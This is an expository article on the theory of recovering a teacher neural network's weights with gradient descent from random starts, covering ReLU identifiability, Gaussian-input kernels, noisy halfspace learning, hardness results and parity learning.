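# Recovering the true weights of a neural network from a random start: what is proved and what fails

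## What it means to recover a network's weights

A neural network turns an input into an output using adjustable numbers called weights, and training adjusts them until the outputs match a set of examples. In the weight recovery problem, a network with fixed, hidden weights labels the data, and a second network is trained on those labels from a random start. Recovery succeeds if the second network ends up with the weights of the first. Theorists like this problem because the right answer is known, whereas with real data nobody can say which weights training should have found. The problem also arises in practice when someone tries to reverse-engineer a network from its answers to queries. *Data Augmentation Techniques to Reverse-Engineer Neural Network Weights from Input-Output Queries* (2025) connects that task to neuroscience, where researchers often model brain circuits as networks.

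The hidden network is the teacher. The network in training is the student.

### Teacher, student and loss

The smallest case is a single neuron. It has a vector w of weights, one for each input coordinate; it takes the inner product w·x with the input x and passes the result through a fixed function, the activation. If the activation is the sign function, the neuron is a halfspace: the points with w·x = 0 form a hyperplane through the origin, and the neuron labels one side +1 and the other −1. The activation in most of the theory is the ReLU, max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones by zero. A network with one hidden layer runs k neurons side by side on the same input and adds their outputs, each multiplied by an output weight:

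f(x) = a₁ ReLU(w₁·x) + … + aₖ ReLU(wₖ·x)

Many theorems fix every output weight at 1 and train only the vectors w₁, …, wₖ.

A loss measures how far the student is from the teacher. For a halfspace, the natural choice is the zero-one loss, which is the fraction of points with the wrong label. For ReLU networks, it is usually half the squared difference between the two outputs. The empirical loss averages this over a finite sample, and the population loss is its expected value over the whole input distribution. Zhong, Song and colleagues (2017) compare the two in *Recovery Guarantees for One-hidden-layer Neural Networks* and study how many samples suffice to find the teacher. Much of the literature uses only the population loss, which simplifies the problem by treating data as unlimited.

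Gradient descent lowers the loss by repeated small steps, each in the direction of steepest decrease. Gradient flow is the limit of infinitely small steps, where time t replaces the step count and the weights follow dw/dt = −∇L(w). Both need a starting point. Random initialisation typically draws every weight from a Gaussian with small variance. The starting point matters because the loss is not convex. It can have saddle points, where training slows down, and spurious local minima, where training can stop for good above the lowest loss.

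A training-time guarantee is a theorem about where a training run ends and how many steps it takes, under stated assumptions on the teacher, the inputs and the start, and with a stated probability. Many theorems establish only one of these. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons*, studied a teacher and a student with two neurons each, where the teacher's two unit vectors are at most 90 degrees apart. They proved that gradient flow on the population loss reaches the teacher's weights from almost every start, without bounding how long this takes. They also bounded the time for one stage of training, the escape from a saddle point, but only for starts with a special structure, which a small random start has with constant probability rather than near certainty.

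### Four kinds of success

The word "learns" covers at least four different outcomes.

The student may fit the sample, meaning its empirical loss is zero, but this alone is a weak guarantee. Suppose the teacher is one ReLU neuron with weight vector v in d dimensions, and the sample has fewer than d points. Some nonzero vector z is then orthogonal to every point in the sample, so a student with weights v + z has the same inner products with those points as the teacher. It fits the sample perfectly however long z is, and its error on fresh inputs can be arbitrarily large. Very wide networks show a subtler gap between fitting the data and recovering the weights, since in lazy training they can fit the data while each weight barely moves from its random start.

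Low excess risk means that the student's loss is close to the best loss in its class. This is the sensible target when no member of the class labels the data perfectly. *Learning Halfspaces and Neural Networks with Random Initialization* (Zhang, Lee and colleagues, 2015) guarantees low excess risk for halfspaces on arbitrary data, measured on the data set itself. The vector that achieves this low loss may still point in a quite different direction from the best one.

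Function recovery means that the student's output equals the teacher's on every input. If the student's class contains the teacher and the inputs are Gaussian, zero population loss is enough, because two continuous functions that differ at a point also differ on a small ball around it, and a Gaussian gives every ball positive probability. With a finite sample, recovery also depends on the architecture. *Finite Samples for Shallow Neural Networks* (2025) considers a ReLU teacher with m neurons in d dimensions, none of them superfluous. It shows that, for a suitable choice of md straight lines, any student of the same width without superfluous neurons that agrees with the teacher along all of the lines is equivalent to it. Both restrictions on the student matter, and the example with v + z shows that agreement on too few points does not guarantee recovery.

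Weight recovery means finding the teacher's weights themselves. It implies function recovery, which implies zero excess risk and, if the labels have no noise, a perfect fit to any sample. None of the converses holds in general, and function recovery fails to imply weight recovery in a way specific to ReLU.

### Different weights, same function

Two changes to a ReLU network's weights never affect the function it computes. One is reordering the neurons in a hidden layer, along with their incoming and output weights. The other is multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by some c > 0 and dividing its output weights by c, which works because ReLU(cz) = c ReLU(z). Weight recovery can therefore only mean recovery up to reordering and rescaling. Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, call weights identifiable when these two changes are the only ones that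 preserve the function. If all output weights are fixed at 1, only the reordering remains.

Redundant neurons also allow different weights to give the same function. A neuron with output weight zero can have any incoming weights, and two neurons whose incoming weights point in the same direction can split their combined contribution in any proportion. A student wider than its teacher can always match it while containing redundant neurons like these.

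The less obvious freedom survives even when no neuron is superfluous. It comes from the identity

max(0, z) − max(0, −z) = z,

which holds for positive and negative z alike. Take three unit vectors in the plane at 120 degrees to each other: u₁ = (1, 0), u₂ = (−1/2, √3/2) and u₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2). They sum to zero. Let the teacher be ReLU(u₁·x) + ReLU(u₂·x) + ReLU(u₃·x), and let the student have the three reversed vectors −u₁, −u₂ and −u₃. By the identity, teacher minus student is

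u₁·x + u₂·x + u₃·x = (u₁ + u₂ + u₃)·x = 0

for every x. At x = (1, 0), for instance, the teacher outputs 1 + 0 + 0 and the student 0 + 1/2 + 1/2. Yet each student vector is 60 degrees away from the nearest teacher vector, and no reordering or rescaling closes that distance. The student has zero loss on any data whatever and has none of the teacher's weights.

Ramakrishnan (2026), in *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks*, proved that when two ReLU networks with one hidden layer compute the same function, reordering, rescaling, waste and this identity account for all the differences between their weights. One example in the paper works just like the 120-degree one. Its three neurons have weight vectors (1, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), which sum to zero, and a constant added to the output absorbs the shifts.

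Suppose a teacher's output weights are all 1 and no two of its vectors uᵢ lie on the same line through the origin. A student of equal width and unit output weights can compute the same function with a different set of vectors only if some group of the teacher's vectors sums to zero. The teacher's output has a crease along the hyperplane perpendicular to each uᵢ. The student must reproduce these k creases with k neurons, so each of its vectors is some uᵢ or −uᵢ. Reversing a group of vectors changes the function by the linear term S·x, where S is the sum of the group, so the two functions agree only if S is zero. Linearly independent vectors contain no such group, so recovering the function also recovers the weights. Zhong and colleagues assume linear independence, which also requires the number of hidden neurons to be no larger than the input dimension.

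Ramakrishnan's main theorem shows that the weights with no freedom beyond reordering and rescaling are dense, so an arbitrarily small change to the 120-degree teacher can make its weights unique. But the reversed student still fits the changed teacher closely. If the teacher's three new vectors sum to a short vector S, the reversed student has a population loss of |S|²/2 under Gaussian inputs. For |S| = 0.1 that is 0.005, about half a percent of the loss of a student that always outputs zero. A rule that stops training once the loss is 99% below that baseline would therefore accept the wrong weights.

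Identifiability is less well understood in deeper networks. Grillo and Montúfar showed that whenever the input and all hidden layers have width at least two, there is an open set of identifiable weights, but they also constructed open sets of weights that are not identifiable even though no neuron can be removed. *Flat oceans* (2026) lists the cases with a complete answer: networks with tanh-type activations, ReLU networks with one hidden layer, and generic three-layer ReLU networks with a bottleneck.

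### Why the inputs are usually Gaussian

Without some assumption about the data, the problem is computationally intractable in the worst case. Zhang and colleagues cite a hardness result for halfspaces: even when some halfspace mislabels at most a small fraction ε of the points, it is NP-hard to find one that mislabels at most a fraction 1/2 − ε, which is hardly better than guessing. In *Globally Optimal Gradient Descent for a ConvNet with Gaussian Inputs*, Brutzkus and Globerson (2017) studied a ReLU network that applies a single weight vector to separate blocks of the input and averages the outputs. They proved that getting the loss below a small threshold is NP-complete for arbitrary inputs, but that gradient descent reaches the global optimum in polynomial time with high probability when the input coordinates are independent standard normals. In their experiments, gradient descent succeeded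 on Gaussian data and failed on another distribution.

The Gaussian assumption also makes the mathematics tractable. The distribution looks the same from every direction, so the population loss depends only on the lengths of the weight vectors and the angles between them. Everything reduces to one quantity, the expected product of two ReLU neurons with weight vectors u and v at angle t:

E[ReLU(u·x) ReLU(v·x)] = |u| |v| ((π − t) cos t + sin t) / (2π)

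Brutzkus and Globerson credit this formula, the Gaussian ReLU kernel, to Cho and Saul (2009). Zimmermann, Grillo and colleagues (2026) give a short derivation in *Removing Spurious Minima for Planar Features by Skip Connections*. For unit vectors u and v separated by an angle t, only the part of x in their plane matters. In polar coordinates, this part has radius R and a uniformly random angle a, measured from u. Both neurons are active when a lies between t − π/2 and π/2, an arc of width π − t, and the product of their outputs there is R² cos a cos(a − t). The integral of cos a cos(a − t) over the arc is ((π − t) cos t + sin t)/2. Multiplying by the average of R², which is 2, and dividing by 2π gives the formula.

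Differentiating with respect to u, for u ≠ 0, gives

∇ᵤ = (1/2π) ( |v| sin t · u/|u| + (π − t) v )

The first term only stretches u along its own direction. The second pulls u toward v, and its strength π − t falls steadily as the angle widens. For unit vectors the values are these, where the last column is the population loss of a one-neuron student u against a one-neuron teacher v:

| Angle t | Kernel | Gradient in u | Loss |
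|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1/2 | v/2 | 0 |
| 90° | 1/(2π) ≈ 0.159 | u/(2π) + v/4 | ≈ 0.341 |
| 180° | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |

At 0 degrees the two neurons coincide, so the kernel is the mean squared output of a ReLU, which is half the variance of its standard normal input. At 90 degrees the neurons are independent, so the kernel is the square of their mean output, 1/√(2π). At 180 degrees they are never active together, so the kernel is zero. The loss column uses the one-neuron formula from *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks* (2026), which is |u|²/4 + |v|²/4 minus the kernel. The zero gradient in the last row means that a student pointing exactly away from its teacher is not pulled toward it.

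For larger networks, one expands the square and sums the kernels over all pairs. In the 120-degree example, the kernels among the three teacher vectors sum to 3 · (1/2) + 6 · 0.0545 ≈ 1.827. The reversed student vectors have the same angles between them, so their kernels have the same sum. Between student and teacher, six pairs are at 60 degrees and three at 180, which gives 6 · 0.3045 + 0 ≈ 1.827. The loss is half of 1.827 − 2 · 1.827 + 1.827, which is zero, as expected.

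Zhong and colleagues point out that the assumption of standard Gaussian inputs can be relaxed slightly. If the inputs are Gaussian with mean zero and a different covariance, one can estimate the covariance and transform the data to the standard case, with some loss of accuracy. No such transformation makes images or text Gaussian, so a theorem for Gaussian inputs does not apply to them.

### The arithmetic of restarts

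Many guarantees hold only with some probability p over the random start. Du, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Learns One-hidden-layer CNN*, for example, proved that gradient descent finds the true weights of a small convolutional network with constant probability, and noted that multiple restarts push the probability toward 1. If r starts are independent, all of them fail with probability (1 − p)ʳ, so at least one succeeds with probability

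1 − (1 − p)ʳ

If each random start independently recovers the weights with probability p, then at p = 1/2, seven starts are enough for a 99% chance that at least one succeeds. At p = 1/10 it takes 44 starts, and at p = 1/100 it takes 459. For small p, the number is roughly 4.6/p. A constant p is therefore nearly as good as certainty, but a p that shrinks exponentially with the input dimension requires exponentially many starts.

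The formula counts successful runs but doesn't identify which of the r runs succeeded. The usual rule is to keep the run with the lowest loss, as Zhang and colleagues do. With noiseless labels and a student at least as wide as the teacher, a successful run drives the loss to zero, while a run in a spurious local minimum levels off above zero. The rule therefore works as long as this gap is larger than the error in estimating the loss from a sample. It cannot distinguish the 120-degree teacher from its reversal, since both have zero loss. The rule also needs a time limit, because a run stalled near a saddle point can look just like one in a local minimum, and without a bound on training time there is no principled way to decide when to restart.

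A theorem's success probability may cover the random draw of both the training sample and the initial weights. Restarting on the same data can fix only an unlucky draw of the weights, because the sample stays the same.

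## Learning halfspaces and networks by repeated random starts

The 2015 paper by Zhang and colleagues uses restarts as its entire method, whereas most of the literature treats them as a fallback. Its guarantee of low excess risk holds for arbitrary data, so the labels need not come from a teacher network, but the number of starts it requires is usually enormous.

For halfspaces, the data are n points xᵢ of length at most 1 with labels yᵢ = ±1, and the student is a single weight vector w. The zero-one loss is discontinuous and therefore awkward to analyse, so Zhang and colleagues replace it with the average of h(−yᵢ w·xᵢ), where h is any L-Lipschitz function, meaning that a change of t in its argument changes its value by at most Lt. Their main example is a ramp that equals 0 below −1/(2L), equals 1 above 1/(2L), and rises linearly in between. As L grows, the ramp approaches the zero-one loss.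 Let w* be the unit vector with the lowest loss on the data.

### Drawing starts from a large sphere

Algorithm 1 draws a direction u uniformly from the unit sphere and scales it to length r ≥ 1. It can then run any optimiser from ru, as long as the loss does not rise and the vector does not grow longer than r. After T rounds, it returns the best vector found.

With r = 1, the obvious analysis bounds the number of draws needed for one to land close to w*. The fraction of the sphere within distance ε of w* shrinks roughly like ε^d, so this number grows exponentially with the dimension d. The proof that the larger radius removes this dependence uses the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma. Suppose N points are projected onto a random s-dimensional subspace and scaled by √(d/s). If s ≥ 12 log N/ε², then with probability at least 1/N, all squared distances between the points are preserved up to a relative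 error of ε. The required s depends on N but not on d.

Zhang and colleagues apply the lemma to the n data points, the origin and w*. Drawing u uniformly from the full sphere is equivalent to drawing a random s-dimensional subspace and then drawing u uniformly from the unit sphere inside it. With probability at least 1/(n + 2), the stretched projection onto this subspace preserves every inner product w*·xᵢ to within 3ε. The projected w* has length about 1 and lies in only s dimensions, so u falls within an angle ε of it with probability at least (ε/π)ˢ⁻¹. If both events occur and r = √(d/s), then ru·xᵢ is within 6ε of w*·xᵢ for every data point, and the loss of ru is at most 6εL above the minimum. The subspace is used only in the proof, not in the algorithm.

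The theorem therefore uses T = (2n + 4)(π/ε)ˢ⁻¹ log(1/δ) rounds and guarantees success with probability at least 1 − δ. Since s grows with log n, T is polynomial in n for fixed ε, but the exponent is about 4,100 when ε = 0.1. With that ε and n = 1,000 points, T has more than 12,000 digits, and s is 8,292, so the lemma helps only if the inputs have more than 8,292 dimensions.

The proof also shows that a successful draw can be nearly orthogonal to w*. The cosine of the angle between ru and w* is about √(s/d), so when d is a hundred times s, the two vectors are about 84 degrees apart. They still give nearly the same predictions on all n points.

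### Guessing predictions instead of weights

Algorithm 2 removes the power of n. Each round picks k data points at random and guesses w*'s output on each by drawing a number uniformly from [−1, 1]. It then finds the vector of length at most 1 whose outputs best fit the guesses in the least-squares sense, which is a convex problem, and may improve that vector with any optimiser. As before, the algorithm keeps the vector from the best round.

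The guess is within ε/2 of all k true outputs with probability at least (ε/4)ᵏ. When that happens, the fitted vector's loss on the k points exceeds that of w* by at most εL. If k = 1/ε², a standard sampling bound shows that moving from the k points to the whole data set adds at most 10εL to this gap with probability at least 1/5. So after T = 5(4/ε)ᵏ log(1/δ) rounds, the excess risk is at most 11εL with probability at least 1 − δ. The same argument works for other norms with a different k. Neither k nor T depends on n or d.

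Setting ε = 0.1 gives k = 100, so the algorithm needs about 40¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁶⁰, draws, ignoring smaller factors. The resulting bound of 1.1L is useless for the ramp with L = 1, whose loss never exceeds 1. Lowering the bound to 0.1 requires ε = 1/110, which gives k = 12,100 and roughly 10³²⁰⁰⁰ draws. The theorem is about which problems are polynomial in principle. Its guarantee doesn't depend on gradient descent, because it holds even if no round does any optimising.

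When L is fixed, the ramp loss barely separates good weight vectors from bad ones on high-dimensional Gaussian inputs. A Gaussian input in d dimensions has length about √d, so fitting such inputs into the unit ball means dividing them by about √d, and w·x is then typically about 1/√d. At d = 10,000 and L = 1, with noiseless labels, the true vector has a ramp loss of about 0.492 and its opposite has about 0.508, so every unit vector has an excess risk below 0.1. Making the ramp steep enough to tell them apart takes L of order √d, but Zhang and colleagues note that their bound is interesting only when (L/ε)² is much smaller than d, since otherwise a grid search over the unit ball is as fast.

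### Why a polynomial in 1/ε is out of reach

For fixed L and ε, Algorithm 2 runs in polynomial time. Zhang and colleagues also prove that, unless RP = NP, no randomised algorithm can reach excess risk ε with probability 1/2 in time polynomial in n, d and 1/ε, even for the ramp with L = 1. Almost no complexity theorist believes that RP = NP. The proof encodes MAX-2-SAT, the NP-hard problem of choosing true or false for n variables to satisfy as many two-variable clauses as possible.

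In the encoding, every clause is a coordinate and a clause holds only if both its conditions hold. Variable i becomes a vector xᵢ with entry +1 in each clause where it appears, −1 where its negation appears, and 0 elsewhere. One more vector, x₀, has all entries equal to 1, and every vector is divided by √d. Consider the problem of finding a unit vector w that makes the sum of |w·xᵢ| as large as possible. For any choice of signs αᵢ, the best w points along the sum of the αᵢxᵢ, so the maximum equals the greatest length this sum can have. Now read the signs as truth values, with variable i true if αᵢ = α₀. The sum's entry for a clause is ±3/√d if the clause holds and ±1/√d if it fails. With S clauses satisfied, the squared length is

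1 + 8S/d

and the optimal value gives away the largest possible S. Neighbouring values of S produce lengths that differ by more than 1/d, so an algorithm with polynomial accuracy would solve MAX-2-SAT. The remaining step adds a coordinate and some heavily weighted points to turn the absolute values into a bounded ramp.

The 2017 version of *On the Learnability of Fully-Connected Neural Networks* describes the exponential dependence on 1/ε as unavoidable unless RP = NP. The 2015 reduction excludes only polynomial dependence and leaves open whether the exponent has to be as large as 1/ε².

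### When low error does reveal the direction

With standard Gaussian inputs, a halfspace through the origin can have low error only if its weight vector points in nearly the right direction. Suppose two weight vectors are at an angle θ. The input's projection onto their plane has a uniformly random direction, and the two halfspaces disagree exactly when that direction falls into one of two opposite wedges, each of angle θ. So they disagree with probability 2θ/(2π) = θ/π. If a student disagrees with its teacher on 1% of inputs, the angle between their weight vectors is 1.8 degrees.

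With noisy labels, if the best halfspace mislabels a fraction opt of the inputs and the student a fraction C·opt, the two disagree on at most a fraction (C + 1)·opt, so the angle between them is at most π(C + 1)·opt. Disagreement also bounds the angle for some non-Gaussian inputs. Diakonikolas, Tzamos and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise Under Structured Distributions*, prove that disagreement is at least a constant times the angle whenever the inputs have mean zero and identity covariance, and every two-dimensional projection has a density that is bounded above, and bounded below near the origin. Log-concave distributions, whose densities have a concave logarithm, satisfy the density conditions when they have this mean and covariance.

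### Gradient descent with noisy labels

Theorists use three main models of label noise. Under random classification noise, every label flips with the same probability η. Under Massart noise, the flip probability may vary from point to point, as long as it stays below some η < 1/2. Under adversarial noise, the labels can be arbitrary, and the learner's error is compared with opt, the error of the best halfspace.

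For Massart noise, Diakonikolas and colleagues run stochastic gradient descent, which uses one fresh example per step, on a smoothed zero-one loss:

L(w) = E[ S(−y w·x / (σ|w|)) ], with S(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ)

This is close to the 2015 setting, with a non-convex Lipschitz loss, but here the inputs are well behaved, which makes a large difference. The loss ignores the length of w, so its gradient only rotates w. It gives most weight to points in a band of width about σ around the student's current boundary. In the plane spanned by w and the teacher w*, the end of the band that a point far from the origin lies in determines its side of the teacher's boundary, so its label turns w toward w*. Only points within about σ/(2 tan θ) of the origin along the band, where θ is the angle between w and w*, can turn w the other way, and for small σ they are few and their pull is weak. Massart noise multiplies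 the average pull of each point by 1 − 2η(x), which weakens the pull but never reverses it.

So every point where the gradient is small lies within a small angle of w* or −w*, and a few fresh labels are enough to choose between the two. The algorithm always starts from the first coordinate axis, so its success does not depend on a lucky start. It uses about d/ε⁴ examples, times a polynomial in 1/(1 − 2η), and with probability at least 9/10 it returns a halfspace that disagrees with the teacher on at most a fraction ε of inputs. Random classification noise is the special case where the flip probability is constant. This approach needs the assumption on the inputs, because for any loss function there are input distributions under which some stationary point lies far from the teacher.

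The argument for small σ fails under adversarial noise, because an adversary can put all of its corrupted labels in the band. The band must then contain well over a fraction opt of the data, so the angle can be resolved only to the order of opt. *Non-Convex SGD Learns Halfspaces with Adversarial Label Noise* (Diakonikolas, Tzamos and colleagues, 2020) shows that with a suitable σ the same loss leads to error O(opt) + ε, from about d/ε⁴ examples, with probability at least 99%. For Gaussian inputs, however, the conditions of the main lemma bound the angle only by about six billion times opt, so the theorem establishes only the scaling.

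Logistic regression and other convex losses have no bad stationary points, but their minimum can be in the wrong place. The same paper constructs one noisy distribution with Gaussian inputs on which minimising any convex loss gives error at least of order opt·√log(1/opt). The noise flips the labels of points far from the origin. A convex loss penalises mistakes more heavily the more confident they are, so those few points shift the minimiser. For Gaussian inputs the effect is mild, since √log(1/opt) is only about 2 at opt = 1%, but it grows for distributions with heavier tails.

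Frei, Cao and Gu (2020), in *Agnostic Learning of Halfspaces with Gradient Descent via Soft Margins*, prove that plain gradient descent on the logistic or hinge loss reaches error of order √opt for a broad class of distributions that includes the log-concave ones. Their bound is the sum of two terms, opt/γ and the probability that an input lies within γ of the best boundary. For log-concave inputs that probability is at most 2γ, so choosing γ ≈ √opt makes both terms of order √opt. If no input lies within γ of the boundary, the second term is zero and the error is of order opt/γ.

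| Noise | Inputs | Method | Error reached | Teacher's direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Massart (includes random) | Log-concave | SGD on smoothed zero-one loss | Within ε of the teacher | Recovered |
| Adversarial | Log-concave | SGD on smoothed zero-one loss | O(opt) + ε | Up to an angle of order opt + ε |
| Adversarial | Log-concave | Gradient descent on logistic loss | About √opt + ε | Up to an angle of order √opt + ε |
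| Adversarial | Gaussian | Polynomial fit, then search | opt + ε | Up to an angle of order opt + ε |
| Massart | Any, with margin γ | SGD on a sequence of convex losses | η + ε | No guarantee |

(For adversarial noise, "the teacher" in the last column means the best halfspace.)

The fourth row comes from *Proper Agnostic Learning of Functions of Halfspaces under Gaussian Marginals* (Tikhonov and Vasilyan, 2026). Like Zhang and colleagues, it aims for error opt + ε, but it measures error with the zero-one loss instead of a Lipschitz loss. The algorithm fits a polynomial of degree about 1/ε² with a regularised logistic loss, finds the few directions in which the polynomial varies most, and searches exhaustively among halfspaces that use only those directions. It runs in time d^O(1/ε²) + (1/ε)^O(1/ε^2.5), while the previous best had 1/ε⁴ and 1/ε⁶ in the exponents. The power of d matches a lower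 bound for statistical-query algorithms, which use only approximate averages over the data, not individual examples. Under Gaussian inputs, a constant-factor guarantee takes little computation, but the exponent for opt + ε still grows with 1/ε².

The last row covers Massart noise when the only assumption on the inputs is a margin. *A Near-optimal Algorithm for Learning Margin Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas and Zarifis, 2025) reaches error η + ε with about 1/(γ²ε²) examples, which is close to the number that evidence suggests efficient algorithms need. Earlier efficient algorithms used 1/(γ⁴ε³). *Learning Noisy Halfspaces with a Margin* (2025) also concludes that Massart noise is no harder than random noise in this setting. But η is only the upper limit on the flip probability, so if most labels are clean and a few flip 40% of the time, an error of 40% satisfies the guarantee.

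Two papers from November 2026 study halfspaces whose boundary need not pass through the origin. Zheng (2026), in *Proper Agnostic Learning of Affine Halfspaces under Log-Concave Marginals*, extends the constant-factor guarantee under adversarial noise to these halfspaces for every full-dimensional log-concave distribution. The polynomial-time algorithm restricts the data to a region where the two classes are roughly balanced, then runs gradient descent on the 2020 smoothed loss in that region.

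Mazumdar, Mukherjee and Vardhan (2026), in *Rare-Tail Statistics For Learning Biased Gaussian Halfspaces with Label Noise*, estimate the direction of w* itself when one label is rare. For example, if the inputs are Gaussian and the label is −1 only when w*·x < −3, the rare label occurs for a fraction p = 0.135% of inputs. Their estimator averages only the inputs with the rare label. Without noise, the expected average points exactly along −w* and has length 3.3. About d/p examples, up to logarithmic factors, are enough to get the direction to the accuracy that matters, whereas averaging over all the data takes about d/p².

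This estimator fails under random classification noise. With 10% of labels flipped, nearly 99% of the examples labelled −1 are ordinary points from the bulk of the distribution, which dilute the signal. Noise that decreases with distance from the boundary does not cause this problem, even if labels at the boundary are flipped half the time. The mislabelled points then come mostly from near the boundary, which lies in the direction −w*, so they move the average in the right direction. Random noise is usually the mildest of the three models, but it is the most troublesome for rare labels because it flips labels at the same rate everywhere. When p is about ε, the best known efficient algorithm for random noise uses about d/ε² examples, although d/ε would suffice with unlimited computing time. A statistical-query lower bound suggests that no efficient algorithm can close this gap.

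### From halfspaces to networks

Zhang and colleagues extend the guessing idea to networks with m layers, where m = 1 is the linear case. The activation is a bounded, 1-Lipschitz function such as tanh, and the absolute values of each neuron's incoming weights sum to at most a constant B (the first layer allows other norms). Hidden layers may have any width because, by the Maurey-Barron-Jones lemma, an average of arbitrarily many bounded functions is within ε of an average of about 1/ε² of them. Algorithm 3 therefore builds each neuron from s = 1/ε² randomly generated smaller networks, again guessing outputs on k sampled points and fitting them by least squares. Its excess risk is at most (2m + 9)εLBᵐ with high probability.

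The number of draws needed multiplies with depth, because all the guesses in the recursion must succeed together. For m = 2 and ε = 0.1, with inputs of Euclidean length at most 1, the exponent in the number of draws rises from 100 to 20,200. The running time is still polynomial in n and d, but it is far too long for the method to be run in practice.

BoostNet, the paper's other algorithm for networks, needs the data to be separable with a margin γ > 0, meaning that some network f in the class satisfies y f(x) ≥ γ at every data point. Then, for any weighting of the data points, some network with one layer fewer has a weighted correlation of at least γ/B with the labels. Such a weak classifier is only a little better than guessing, but AdaBoost can combine many of them into a strong one. Each round trains a weak classifier with Algorithm 3, then raises the weight of the points that the combination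 so far gets wrong. After 16B² log(n + 1)/γ² rounds, the combined network classifies every point correctly with margin at least γ/16, with probability at least 1 − δ.

Each weak classifier only has to come within γ/(2B) of the best, however small the target error ε is. The running time is therefore exponential in 1/γ rather than in 1/ε. With a constant margin, BoostNet reaches error ε on fresh data in time polynomial in d and 1/ε. The paper extends this to labels that flip at random with probability η < 1/2. A kernel-based learner from Zhang, Lee and Jordan's *ℓ1-regularized Neural Networks are Improperly Learnable in Polynomial Time* first predicts the clean labels, and BoostNet then trains on its predictions. "Improperly" means that the kernel learner's output is not itself a network of the class.

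These methods do not recover the true weights. A two-layer BoostNet adds one hidden neuron per round, so with B = 1, γ = 0.1 and 50,000 data points it ends up with 17,312 hidden neurons, even if the network that separated the data had three.

The exponential dependence on 1/γ has its own hardness result, which starts from intersections of halfspaces. These are functions that equal +1 only where every one of a list of halfspaces equals +1. Klivans and Sherstov (2006) showed that, under a cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm learns intersections of dᶜ halfspaces for a constant c > 0. Zhang and colleagues turn such an intersection into a small ReLU network. Each halfspace has integer weights and an offset of one half, so its score is at least 1/2 on the positive side and at most −1/2 on the negative side. One neuron per halfspace computes ReLU(−c · score), which is zero if the point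 satisfies the halfspace and at least c/2 if it does not. The network

f(x) = c/4 − (sum of the neurons)

is c/4 inside the intersection and at most −c/4 outside. After rescaling to respect the norm bound, the margin is still at least one over a polynomial in d. An algorithm with running time polynomial in 1/γ would therefore learn intersections of halfspaces efficiently.

### Parities, and why gradient descent stalls on them

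The paper's one experiment compares BoostNet with ordinary backpropagation on noisy parities. Each input is a vector of 50 random signs, and the label is the product of two hidden coordinates in one task and five in the other. The experiment flips 10% of the labels, so the best achievable error is 0.1. It uses 25,000 points for training, 5,000 for validation and 20,000 for testing. Both methods produce two-layer tanh networks, and each method's result is the best of ten independent runs. On the degree-2 parity, both succeed with a few hidden neurons. On the degree-5 parity, BoostNet succeeds with about 50 hidden neurons, while backpropagation does no better than random guessing.

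Zhang and colleagues suggest that BoostNet is less likely than backpropagation to get trapped in a bad local optimum. Their theorems do not explain BoostNet's success, because they ran Algorithm 3 with one random draw per weak classifier, while the theory requires an astronomical number. Later work suggests that backpropagation fails because the signal is too weak to detect, not because it gets trapped.

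Let k be the degree of the parity. To first order, a neuron's gradient in coordinate i depends on the average of y·xᵢ times some function of w·x. Since xᵢ² = 1, y·xᵢ is a product of k − 1 coordinates if i is one of the hidden coordinates and k + 1 otherwise. The two averages differ slightly, and gradient descent can use only this difference to tell hidden coordinates from irrelevant ones. At a random start with weights of similar size, the average for a hidden coordinate is of order d^(−(k−1)/2), while n samples produce random fluctuations of order 1/√n. With d = 50, k = 5 and 25,000 samples, the signal is about 0.0004 and the noise is about 0.006. For k = 2 the signal is about 0.14, well above the noise. These are only order-of-magnitude estimates, but they fit the 2015 result.

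They also agree with the known bounds, which an appendix to *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) lists. A statistical-query learner needs on the order of dᵏ queries to learn a degree-k parity, which translates into about dᵏ⁻¹ samples. For ordinary networks with random, rotation-invariant starts, researchers conjecture a similar bound on the number of gradient steps and have proved it in special cases such as gradient descent with added noise.

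Gradient descent can come close to this limit. Daniely and Malach (2020), in *Learning Parities with Neural Networks*, proved that gradient descent on depth-two networks learns sparse parities under certain input distributions for which no linear method on fixed features can do so efficiently. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) took uniformly random signs as inputs and found that many kinds of networks solve the problem in about d^O(k) steps. In the case the paper analyses, gradient flow has an error of at least 49% for almost the entire run and then converges abruptly. It makes steady progress during this plateau, as the small difference in the gradient slowly amplifies the hidden coordinates. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) calls this mechanism a Fourier gap. *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (2024) reaches the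 limit with a variant of gradient descent that uses only the sign of each gradient coordinate.

Other algorithms are not subject to this limit. Without label noise, each example is a linear equation modulo 2 in the unknown set of coordinates, so Gaussian elimination finds the parity in polynomial time, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains. This works because elimination uses individual examples exactly, whereas gradient descent uses averages. Elimination fails when some labels are flipped, but the classical Blum-Kalai-Wasserman algorithm learns noisy parities of any degree in subexponential time.

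A loss landscape without traps does not guarantee that gradient descent succeeds either. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) studies learning the parity of all n input bits with a tree tensor network, a model that multiplies small arrays of weights along a tree. The loss has no spurious local minimum of minimum norm. From a point where the network has learned half of the parity, a path of decreasing loss exists, but every such path has order at least n/2. The loss along it is flat to all lower orders, so gradient descent has almost no slope to follow near that point.

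## One ReLU neuron: when gradient descent finds the true vector

When the target is a parity, the gradient at a random start contains almost no information about the hidden coordinates. For a single ReLU neuron with Gaussian inputs, the gradient instead points partly toward the teacher's vector v from nearly every start, and two equations describe the whole path of gradient descent.

Let the student have weights w at an angle t to v, and let s be training time. On the one-neuron population loss from the first section, written F(w) from here on, gradient flow is

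dw/ds = −w/2 + (1/2π) ( |v| sin t · w/|w| + (π − t) v )

Only the pull toward v turns the student. Its part perpendicular to w has size (π − t) |v| sin t / (2π), and dividing by |w| converts this sideways speed into a turning speed:

dt/ds = −(π − t) sin t · |v| / (2π |w|)

The right side is negative for every angle strictly between 0 and 180 degrees, so the angle shrinks from every start that is not exactly opposite to v. In two or more dimensions, a random start is exactly opposite with probability zero. In one dimension this happens half the time, and training then fails.

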